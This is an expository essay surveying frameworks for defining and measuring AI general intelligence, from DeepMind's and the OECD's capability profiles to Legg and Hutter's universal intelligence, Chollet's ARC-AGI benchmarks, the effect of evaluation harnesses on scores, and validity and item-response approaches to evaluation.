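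Five people tried Turn Bench and found it trivial, but a sample of five can only place a system at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. The blog post also questions whether language models have "cognitive abilities", and whether systems that score well on Turn Bench would also do well on real tasks.

Another entry shows how hard it is to test one faculty at a time. Lothian (2026), in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, measured planning by asking models to assign employees to shifts. Each model's schedule is scored from 0 to 100 against the best possible schedule, which optimisation software can calculate. The average across models fell from 81.5 on small schedules to 28.6 on large ones. GPT-5.4 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on medium schedules (85.4 to 53.6) but lower on large ones (31.2 to 47.6), so which model plans better depends on the size of the schedule. The largest schedule has 3,360 slots, and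 a model could fail by losing track of them even if its plan was sound. Lothian gives no human scores, so nobody can convert these results into percentiles.

The profiles in the DeepMind paper are all of hypothetical systems, and there seems to be no published profile of a real one. The competition produced some of the missing tests, but a profile also requires data from a large sample of people for all ten faculties. Until somebody collects that data, the framework is only a plan for measuring AI.

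### The OECD's five-level scales

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has taken a different approach. In June 2025 it released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which rate AI on nine human abilities. Three concern the physical world: vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence. The other six are language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition combined with critical thinking, and knowledge combined with learning and memory. The OECD also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, but left it out of the release.

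Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information with Google Search, and level 5 requires every aspect of the human ability. AI's rating on each scale is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains how experts produced the scales and ratings. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales over five years, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. To rate AI, the experts used formal tests where they could, along with competitions and studies of individual systems. They relied on their own judgment where there wasn't enough evidence, most often at the higher levels and in areas such as social interaction and creativity.

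Models such as GPT-4o received level 3 for language, according to *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills*, a summary by the digital-policy project CADE. They handled several kinds of input and understood meaning well, but they made things up and had limited ability to learn as they went.

Expert judgment lets the OECD cover abilities that have no good tests yet, and a policy maker can understand a level without knowing any benchmarks. But the levels are harder to compare than percentiles, because some scales use average human performance as the reference and others use expert performance. The ratings also describe the state of the art across all AI and robotics. One rating may be based on a language model and another on a robot, so the nine ratings together may not describe any existing system.

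The ratings are also old, since the experts finalised them in November 2024, before GPT-5 or any 2026 model. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, but no newer ratings seem to have appeared. The OECD (2026) has used the indicators to estimate how close AI is to the abilities that each occupation requires. It found AI closest to routine information processing and administrative work, and furthest from jobs that depend on judgment in context, understanding other people and taking responsibility. If the ratings are too low, AI will look further from meeting each occupation's requirements than it is.

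### A list without a theory

Critics can object that a list of faculties is not enough without a theory of how they are related. An evaluator who has only the list cannot tell whether a faculty is missing, whether two entries cover the same ability, or whether an entry matters for machines. This is a real difficulty, because the two lists differ. The OECD has a scale for creativity, which Google DeepMind leaves out. Unlike the OECD, Google DeepMind has separate faculties for attention and executive functions. It also separates learning from memory, which the OECD combines.

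Burnell and colleagues acknowledge much of the overlap. They cite process overlap theory in saying that the faculties overlap and build on one another, but they don't use it to work out how much the faculties overlap. They note that many psychologists consider selective attention an executive function, and that learning and memory may be hard to test separately. They list working memory under executive functions, although it also involves memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. So a system whose only weakness is that it is easily distracted might score poorly on attention, executive functions and problem solving.

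Burnell and colleagues' best reply is that a profile does not need a finished theory. They never add the ten scores together, so counting an ability twice does not distort a total the way it would in the CHC-based score. An evaluator who finds three low scores can run further tests to see whether they have the same cause. Researchers could also use results from many systems to see which faculties rise and fall together, then merge some and add others. They need to collect those results first, which is a good reason to start with an imperfect list.

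The reply works for finding a system's weaknesses, but less well for deciding whether a system has reached human-level generality. For that, Burnell and colleagues look at all ten faculties, and the more faculties there are, the harder it is to pass on every one. If the faculties correlate at 0.6, about one adult in eight is above the median on all ten, compared with about one in five for a list of five. Burnell and colleagues say that a system that lags behind people on even one faculty clearly lacks the generality of human intelligence. That follows only if the faculty matters for what the system has to do, and they accept that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

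## Defining intelligence without a list of human abilities

The CHC domains and Google DeepMind's faculties both come from research on people, so an evaluator who uses them has to guess which human abilities matter in a machine. Some researchers avoid this guess by first defining intelligence in a way that could apply to a person, a dog or a program, and then working out what to test. They disagree about whether to define it as success across many environments, efficient learning, or success at goals that are new to the system.

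### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what experts' definitions of intelligence have in common. From these shared features, they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed the definition as a formula.

In their framework, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing how many will land heads. With fair coins, always guessing one wins half the time. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, guessing two wins 64% of the time and guessing one wins only 32%, so an agent that learns from the tosses will switch to guessing two.

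The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

$E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that give a total reward of at most 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight.

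There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, which is also the correct answer on an IQ test, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. If simple environments count for more, agents that expect simple patterns will do better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

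Complexity is different from difficulty. An environment can have intricate rules and still give the full reward whatever the agent does, which makes it complex but very easy. The formula gives such an environment a low weight because its description is long.

Legg and Hutter check the formula against some example agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A program that records which action earned the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats it, scores higher because it gains a little reward in many environments. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. It weighs every environment consistent with its observations and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

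Legg and Hutter don't know how a person would score on their measure. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so they think some learning algorithms might score higher. This would be a strange result for a definition based on descriptions of human intelligence, but it is possible because the measure gives less weight to tasks that take more bits to describe. A task that takes at least 1,000 bits can add no more than $2^{-1000}$ to the score, however well the agent does it.

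### How the reference machine changes the ranking

Imagine only two environments exist, a corridor of complexity 3 and a market of complexity 5. Agent A earns 0.9 in the corridor and 0.1 in the market. Agent B earns 0.3 in the corridor and 0.9 in the market.

| | Corridor weight | Market weight | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor 3 bits, market 5 bits | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.116 | 0.066 |
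| Corridor 5 bits, market 3 bits | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.041 | 0.122 |

In the first row, A is the more intelligent agent, although B has the higher plain average. The second row scores the same agents using a reference machine on which the market has the shorter program, which makes B the more intelligent agent.

Mathematicians usually ignore the choice of machine, because switching machines changes an object's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. Ten bits hardly matter for a file whose shortest description is a million bits long, but in the formula for universal intelligence the complexity is an exponent, so ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of machine can change how agents rank, but expect this to matter little for highly intelligent agents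 if the reference machine is simple.

Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows how heavily scores can depend on the choice of reference machine without such a restriction. In one example environment, the agent's first action leads either to full reward forever or to no reward forever. On a machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. Leike and Hutter prove that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close as you like to the maximum. AIXI, the best agent on its own machine, can score near the bottom on another. Hutter helped to invent the measure, but he and Leike conclude that it is "entirely subjective".

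The machines in their proofs are contrived, with very short programs for bizarre worlds. Excluding them would require a rule for deciding which machines are natural. Markus Müller looked for such a rule by comparing how long a program each machine needs to imitate the others, and found that the calculation has no stable answer. Evaluators could require a machine that is easy to imitate on some standard computer, but they would then have to choose that computer. Whoever uses the measure therefore decides which environments count as simple, much as Hendrycks and colleagues had to decide how much weight to give each domain.

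### Why nobody can calculate the score

The sum has infinitely many terms, and no program can calculate $K$ for every environment. A computer can keep finding shorter programs that describe an environment, but it cannot always confirm that it has found the shortest. To do that, it would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those never stop running, and there is no general method for identifying which. Legg and Veness (2011) write in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test.

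Legg and Hutter suggest testing an agent on a large random sample of environments and replacing $K$ with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. Hernández-Orallo had already done something similar for letter sequences in the C-Test. The sequence "a, d, g, j" has complexity 9 and continues with m. The sequence "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has complexity 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between two simple sequences. The test gave sensible results when people took it, and in 2007 Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test. Their main criticism is that the test-taker only has to predict, not act.

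Sampling does not remove the problem of the reference machine. Somebody still has to choose the programming language for the environments, and an environment that takes one line in one language may take twenty in another.

### The no-free-lunch objection

The no-free-lunch theorem states that any two problem-solving methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. For example, one program might predict the last digit of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s by repeating the second digit, while another always predicts that the digit will change. Each is right for four of the eight possible strings, as is any other rule based on the first two digits. Bruce Edmonds argued that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible.

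Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes every problem counts equally, while their measure gives simple problems more weight. Suppose that 000 and 111 count four times as much as each of the other six strings. The program that predicts a repeat now scores 10 of the 14 units of weight, or 71%, and its rival scores 29%. They add that another theorem might still limit every agent a computer could run, which would suggest that their definition is too broad.

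The reply is correct, but it means that an agent is generally intelligent only under a particular weighting of environments, and Leike and Hutter's results show how much the choice of weighting matters. Defenders would have to argue that weighting by simplicity is right for the world that AI systems work in. People solve puzzles by looking for simple patterns, which is some evidence for this, but that evidence comes from human experience, which the definition was supposed to do without.

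### Intelligence as efficient learning

Legg and Hutter define intelligence without regard to how an agent earns its rewards. They accept that a huge table of precomputed answers would be intelligent if it worked across enough environments. François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks such a table has skill without intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can give a system skill at any task they know in advance by building in knowledge or adding training data.

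Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice on tasks that neither could prepare for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. A fair comparison has to account for what each system knew at the start (Chollet's "priors"), how much practice it had (his "experience"), and how different the final test is from the practice.

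He measures that difference as generalisation difficulty. Write $H(s)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces $s$, and $H(s\mid t)$ for the length when the program can use $t$ for free. For a task $T$, practice sequence $C$ and required skill level $\theta$,

$$GD^{\theta}_{T,C}=\frac{H(Sol^{\theta}_{T}\mid TrainSol^{opt}_{T,C})}{H(Sol^{\theta}_{T})}.$$

$Sol$ is the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and $TrainSol$ is the shortest one that does perfectly on the practice puzzles. Suppose the largest shape in every practice puzzle is red, but the correct test answer is the largest shape, whatever its colour. "Pick the red one" solves every practice puzzle but fails the test. If the program for the test is 200 bits long, and turning the practice program into it takes 50 bits, the generalisation difficulty is 50/200, or 0.25. It would be zero if the practice program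 already passed the test. This formula also depends on shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly either.

Chollet rejects a universal scale for all intelligence. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Scores on running, swimming and basketball would correlate across people and produce a general fitness factor, but a very fit person would still be helpless on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points, but they are worse at finding the longest route than a program that goes to the farthest point each time.

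He concludes that researchers have to choose a range of tasks to test, and that human tasks are the only range they can sensibly assess at present. People are therefore still the standard of comparison in his definition, even though it doesn't list human abilities.

Chollet also makes an assumption about what people know at birth, which he takes from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. According to the theory, infants expect the world to contain solid objects that persist and agents that pursue goals, and they have some sense of small numbers and basic geometry. A fair test may rely only on these four kinds of knowledge, which rules out language, arrows, pictures of cats and games such as chess. Chollet admits that psychologists have not settled the exact list.

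*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet would probably accept this, because he wanted a definition that would help researchers build better tests and does not claim that his is the only true one.

### From the definition to the ARC puzzles

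Chollet's own test is ARC, now a series called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

A score on these puzzles is just the percentage solved. Nobody calculates the system's priors, its experience or the generalisation difficulty, which are all part of the definition. The designers try to control for these by inventing puzzles that need only core knowledge and by keeping the test puzzles secret. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than 1,000. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to efficiency, which is what Chollet set out to measure.

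A bigger problem is what language models have learned before the test starts. Chollet's formal set-up assumes that a system begins each task with only its built-in knowledge, but a language model begins with everything it learned from an enormous amount of text. Chollet says the test shouldn't be used on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Taken literally, this rule would exclude every language model on the leaderboard. Keeping the puzzles secret prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar puzzles.

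ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is closer to the definition. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The score depends on action efficiency, or how few moves a player needs to solve a game on first encounter (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A system beats the benchmark if, on average, it is at least as efficient as people.

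### The ARC-AGI record

People can solve all of these tests, though one person may not solve every puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles of the first version, and that at least one of them solved each puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. A puzzle that eight out of ten people failed would still count as solvable, so a typical person may score well below 100%.

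The best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 contest, whose results came out in December, and that the winner, Fields Model, reached 91.25%. Entries must run offline, so these are purpose-built systems rather than commercial models on a company's servers.

The most closely watched ARC-AGI-3 result is for GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, published two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.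 The table shows Astra's score at each reasoning setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in that harness. Sol had also gained from a change of harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling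 two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol's score tripled when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

Faisal reports that in December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the Provider Adapter, and Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Tufa Labs had also won a mid-year prize with what ARC Prize describes as a small language model that writes and runs Python code, treating each game as a programming problem.

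### What a nearly perfect score shows

ARC Prize regards Astra's result as a major milestone, but does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test much less than that, because they are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, so it did not change its standard after Astra's result.

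Astra's performance is still impressive compared with people's. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves, counting only the people who completed it. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

The best models either don't understand a game or, once they do, play it about as efficiently as people. This contradicts ARC Prize's prediction that efficiency would remain a clear difference between people and AI even after AI systems could finish the games.

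Whether Astra is efficient depends on what the test counts. The score counts moves within a game and leaves out the training that came before it. People also bring years of experience to the games, but nobody has shown that the two kinds of preparation are comparable. The score also leaves out computing costs. Astra's runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, while ARC Prize estimates that powering a person's brain for one game would cost 0.067 cents in electricity. Legg and Hutter would ignore this difference. In their view, a rat that could learn and solve problems like a human would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Chollet's definition puts more weight on efficiency, but it concerns the use of knowledge and practice rather than electricity.

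The two harnesses also raise the question of what counts as part of the system. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and uses that harness to compare companies' models on equal terms. But the Provider Adapter seems fairer for judging how quickly Astra learns. Human players did not lose their train of thought between moves, so a model that does faces a different task. The 37-point gap may mostly reflect how much Astra depends on remembering its own reasoning.

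Aguilera Briones objects that ARC-AGI might measure skill at one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. The results so far show that Astra can work out hidden rules and goals in unfamiliar games, which takes more than recalling answers, but they cannot rule out this objection. To show that Astra learns other skills as efficiently, researchers would need tests that look nothing like ARC-AGI, such as learning an invented language or taking over an unfamiliar office job.

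ARC-AGI is therefore better for finding weaknesses than for confirming intelligence. If a system needs far more moves than people do, and the harness isn't the cause, then it doesn't learn every skill as efficiently as a person. It may still have weaknesses that these games don't reveal even if it needs fewer moves. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself.

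### Novel goals, achievement and expertise

Gignac and Szodorai consider Chollet's definition too narrow because learning is only one part of human intelligence. They object that Legg and Hutter's definition does not require the agent's goals to be new to it. Gignac and Szodorai define artificial intelligence as a system's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal through computational algorithms. They define human intelligence the same way, except that perceptual and cognitive processes replace the algorithms.

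Intelligence involves handling novel problems, whereas achievement and expertise can come from practice. A student who has worked through every past paper may do better in an exam than a quicker student who has seen none. The exam measures what each has achieved, but it is a poor guide to which would cope better with an unfamiliar problem. In 2024, before the ARC-AGI-3 results, Gignac and Szodorai concluded that AI systems had shown achievement, and perhaps some expertise, but that there was far less evidence of intelligence.

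The word "maximal" also matters because people do not always use the ability they have. General intelligence correlates only about 0.45 with how much people typically engage in intellectual activity. If the same idea applies to AI, an evaluator should look for the conditions under which a system performs best. On this definition, Astra's score of 99.9% is more informative than its 62.7%, as long as the harness does not solve the games for it.

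To measure intelligence as they define it, Gignac and Szodorai want standardised tasks that are new to the test-taker and have clearly right or wrong answers. Ideally, the test-taker should not know what type of question to expect. Few adults meet this ideal, and a language model that has read about IQ tests, number sequences and ARC puzzles does not.

Gignac and Szodorai's own example of clear scoring is a vocabulary question on the word "ambiguous". People can answer it only if they have already learned the word, so under the novelty rule it measures achievement. Vocabulary can still indicate general ability in people who had similar chances to learn the words, but not in a model trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

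Evaluators often cannot establish that a task is new to a model because they cannot see the training data. Even with full access, they would have to decide how similar a training example must be for the task not to count as new. A search for exact copies would miss a translated or reworded version. Chollet's generalisation difficulty would measure novelty precisely, but nobody can calculate it for a real model. Novelty also differs between models. If one developer trained on thousands of games like those in ARC-AGI-3 and another did not, the same test would measure practice in one model and something closer to intelligence in the other.

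Unsolved problems avoid part of this difficulty, because no training data can contain a solution that nobody has found. OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 Sol solved several long-standing problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. If so, the goal was new, and Sol can do more than recall answers. But a mathematician who solves such a problem uses years of expertise as well as intelligence, and a model may combine known methods in a way that nobody had tried. The result therefore doesn't show how well Sol would handle a problem for which its training offered no useful methods.

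Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI for the same reason. Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but could hardly play simple games until the company changed two settings. Both tests presented new problems, but the mathematics drew on far more of what Sol had already learned. An evaluator can make it likely that the answer is new by keeping a task secret and writing it after a model's training has ended. The evaluator should also say whether the rules, the format and the useful methods were new to the model, and which of these nobody could check.

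## Measuring tasks and consequences instead of intelligence

If intelligence means skill at unfamiliar tasks, evaluators need to know what a model has already seen, and they usually cannot find out. Some researchers would stop trying to measure intelligence, whichever theory of it is right, and instead test systems on the work people want done or the harm the systems might cause. Their reasons differ and partly conflict. One group thinks intelligence is too unstable a concept to guide testing and wants to measure generality, meaning performance across many tasks. Another thinks people are specialists, so "general" intelligence is the wrong description of the goal. Others argue that evidence can only support particular claims about a system, so evaluators should first decide which claim they want to test.

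### Generality without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, find three assumptions behind intelligence benchmarks such as ARC-AGI. The first, generality, is that a system should do well at many tasks. The second, stability, is that a fixed set of tasks is enough to judge it. The third, realism, is that intelligence is a real property that explains the results. Dhar and colleagues keep only generality. They argue that researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is, and that the models with the best ARC-AGI scores are not always the ones people prefer.

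They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks, $Q$. Hernández-Orallo used the same weighted average for task-oriented evaluation, and someone still has to choose $Q$.

To show that generality does not depend on the other two assumptions, Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot on all three sports. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports and fails because their demands conflict. The comparison is unfair to the second engineer, since the first one knew about polo. It also doesn't refute the third engineer's idea, because Dhar and colleagues allow the hidden property to have any number of dimensions, so three numbers, one for each sport, would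 fit any robot's results. The example does show that an engineer can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden cause.

An average can also hide important differences. Two systems may have the same average although one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. Dhar and colleagues therefore plot success against difficulty, and adapt a second measure of generality from work by Hernández-Orallo and others:

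$$\Gamma_M=\frac{1}{S_M},\qquad S_M^2=\int_0^\infty (h-\bar h_M)^2\,\psi_M(h)\,dh.$$

Here $\psi_M(h)$ is the success rate of model $M$ at difficulty $h$, and $\bar h_M$ is the average difficulty of the tasks $M$ solves. Generality is high when a system's successes are close together on the difficulty scale. Suppose system X solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none beyond, while system Y solves every task up to difficulty 10. The formula gives X a generality of 1.2 and Y only 0.11, although Y solves every task X does and many harder ones. An evaluator would have to report generality alongside the average.

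The plot also needs a single difficulty scale for all tasks. If one model is better at proofs than at film recommendations, and another is the reverse, no single order of difficulty fits both. An evaluator who chooses one order is assuming something about how the tasks are related, and that relation is part of what a theory of abilities would describe.

Dhar and colleagues also use learning theory to show that testing on $n$ tasks instead of one reduces the error in the estimated average by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. If a model's success rate typically varies by 20 points between tasks, an estimate from one task is typically off by 20 points, and an estimate from 100 tasks by 2. (Their final formula also implies that adding questions to the same tasks could eliminate the error, which cannot be right because those questions don't measure how the model does on other tasks.) The $\sqrt{n}$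 result assumes that the evaluator draws the tasks independently from $Q$. In practice, benchmark designers choose tasks that they can write and mark, so a larger benchmark may give a more precise estimate of the average over that kind of task instead of the average over $Q$.

### The case for specialisation

Dhar and colleagues defend generality partly because narrow systems tend to break when their tasks change. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, that AI should specialise. Their co-author Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, has long criticised the idea of general intelligence. In their view, people seem general to themselves only because they cannot see their blind spots. Evolution made people good at walking, seeing and planning, which they needed to survive, but not at chess. Magnus Carlsen may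 be the best human player ever, but it is no longer hard to write a program that easily beats him, so he is good only by human standards.

LeCun had made the same argument on a podcast, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered him on X in December 2025, as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis said that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he regarded the brain as an approximate Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. He argued that such a system could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it more remarkable that people invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering than that they play it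 imperfectly.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For evaluation, this is a good answer to the Turing machine argument. With unlimited time and memory, a 1980s home computer could also run any program, so this kind of generality does not distinguish the systems evaluators want to compare. Hassabis's point about invention is harder to dismiss. Evolution did not prepare people for physics or aircraft design, and most of the problems people cannot handle are ones nobody will ever want to solve.

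Goldfeder and colleagues think a goal for AI should be feasible, consistent and measurable. They reject Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as infeasible with finite resources, and the CHC-based definition as inconsistent, because it treats the breadth of human abilities as general. They say nobody could properly assess whether an AI meets OpenAI's definition, which requires it to outperform people at most economically valuable work, because the list of tasks keeps growing.

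Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence as an alternative. A system has this ability if it can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast the system learns. This is close to Chollet's definition, but Goldfeder and colleagues don't want human performance as the standard and object to calling the result general.

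Their main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They expect a system that also had to fold laundry would be worse at predicting protein shapes, because the two tasks would compete for limited capacity. They recognise that some general-purpose models work well, but say these models succeed by sending each query to a specialised part of the network. This makes their claim hard to refute, since a generalist that beat every specialist could count as a collection of specialists.

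Goldfeder and colleagues' own definition is also hard to assess. "Any task humans can do" is at least as long a list as the one they criticise OpenAI for. They leave open which tasks are useful enough to count and regard the question as largely separate from their argument, but an evaluator has to choose some tasks before measuring how fast a system learns them. A system that learns to predict protein shapes in a day but takes a year to learn to fold laundry is fast or slow depending on which task matters. Systems may also rank differently if the evaluator measures speed in practice examples or computing power instead of hours.

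### Validity for a particular claim

An evaluator can avoid deciding between breadth and specialisation by asking what a score is for. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that validity depends on the claim someone bases on a test, so the same score can support one claim and not another. They build on Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote that researchers validate an inference rather than a test.

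Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish constructs from criteria, which an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on the exercises in a particular textbook. Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The table shows how the evidence needed changes with the claim.

| Claim based on a GPQA score | Main evidence needed |
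|---|---|
| The model is good at multiple-choice science questions | GPQA covers the relevant topics, and the result holds for other questions and formats |
| The model would do well in a doctoral qualifying exam | GPQA scores predict scores on such exams |
| The model has general reasoning ability | GPQA scores agree with other tests of reasoning and do not merely reflect memorised knowledge |

The evidence published with GPQA gives some support to the first claim, because experts wrote the questions and did much better on them than non-experts. Salaudeen and colleagues find nothing in that evidence to show that GPQA predicts later exam results or to distinguish reasoning from knowledge of the subject.

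This approach lets evaluators use a test that psychologists would find theoretically unsatisfying. If scores on olympiad mathematics problems reliably predict how well models answer linear algebra questions, a university could use the scores for that prediction even if nobody agrees what "mathematical reasoning" is.

The amount of evidence a claim needs should also depend on what happens if the claim is wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues want independent replication before anyone relies on a model's reasoning to decide which patients to treat first, but would accept less evidence for a puzzle game. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a similar rule for regulators. Institutions would have to present a "validity case" for each consequential claim, and an assessor would weigh the evidence against how severe and reversible the possible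 errors are. The paper sets no universal accuracy threshold, and it warns against combining the evidence into a single risk score, because strong evidence on one point could hide a serious weakness on another.

### Stating a theory of capability

*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that evaluators who report only task scores still rely on a theory. Averaging the scores treats every question as equally informative and every error as random. This is classical test theory, in which an observed score is the sum of a true score and an error that averages to zero.

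Item response theory, which Kovacs and Conway use for people, assumes an underlying ability and lets questions differ. With a single ability $\theta$, the chance of a correct answer to question $i$ is

$$P_i(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i\theta-b_i)}},$$

where $b_i$ reflects the question's difficulty and $a_i$, its discrimination, is how sharply the question separates stronger systems from weaker ones.

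Skill-mastery models, which Jo and Wilson call cognitive diagnostic models, replace a single ability with a list of skills. The evaluator decides which skills each question requires. For example, 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. The model might give a system with both skills a 90% chance of answering correctly, because it may still slip, and a system without them a 20% chance, because it may guess correctly. The model produces a skill profile for each system but doesn't rank systems overall unless the evaluator adds a rule for combining the skills.

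The imaginary results below show how an average and an item response model can give different results. Every $b_i$ is zero, so a system with an ability of zero has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. Questions 5 and 6 have four times the discrimination of the others.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Average | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | | |
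| System A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% | −0.47 |
| System B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.78 |

System A has the higher average score, but B has the higher estimated ability because this model ranks systems by the total discrimination of the questions they answered correctly, which is 2 for A and 4.5 for B. Six questions are far too few for a firm conclusion, and B's lead would be misleading if questions 5 and 6 had leaked into its training data.

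Such reversals may not be common. Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, and the two methods mostly ranked them in the same order. The choice of skills made a clearer difference. In their skill-mastery model, poor film recommendations lowered a system's social reasoning score. A more elaborate model added world knowledge as a separate skill and attributed some of the errors to it, so the social reasoning scores rose markedly although no answer had changed.

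Jo and Wilson also point out that AI systems' errors are often systematic. Rewording a question, changing a model's settings or adding an earlier conversation can shift the model's results in a consistent direction.

They therefore want evaluators to publish an evaluation card that states what a higher score means, whether the tasks divide into skills, which sources of variation (such as wording) the evaluator averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under other plausible theories. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a separate proposal, reviewed 52 studies and found that researchers use "evaluation" for anything from a narrow performance test to an assessment of systemic risk.

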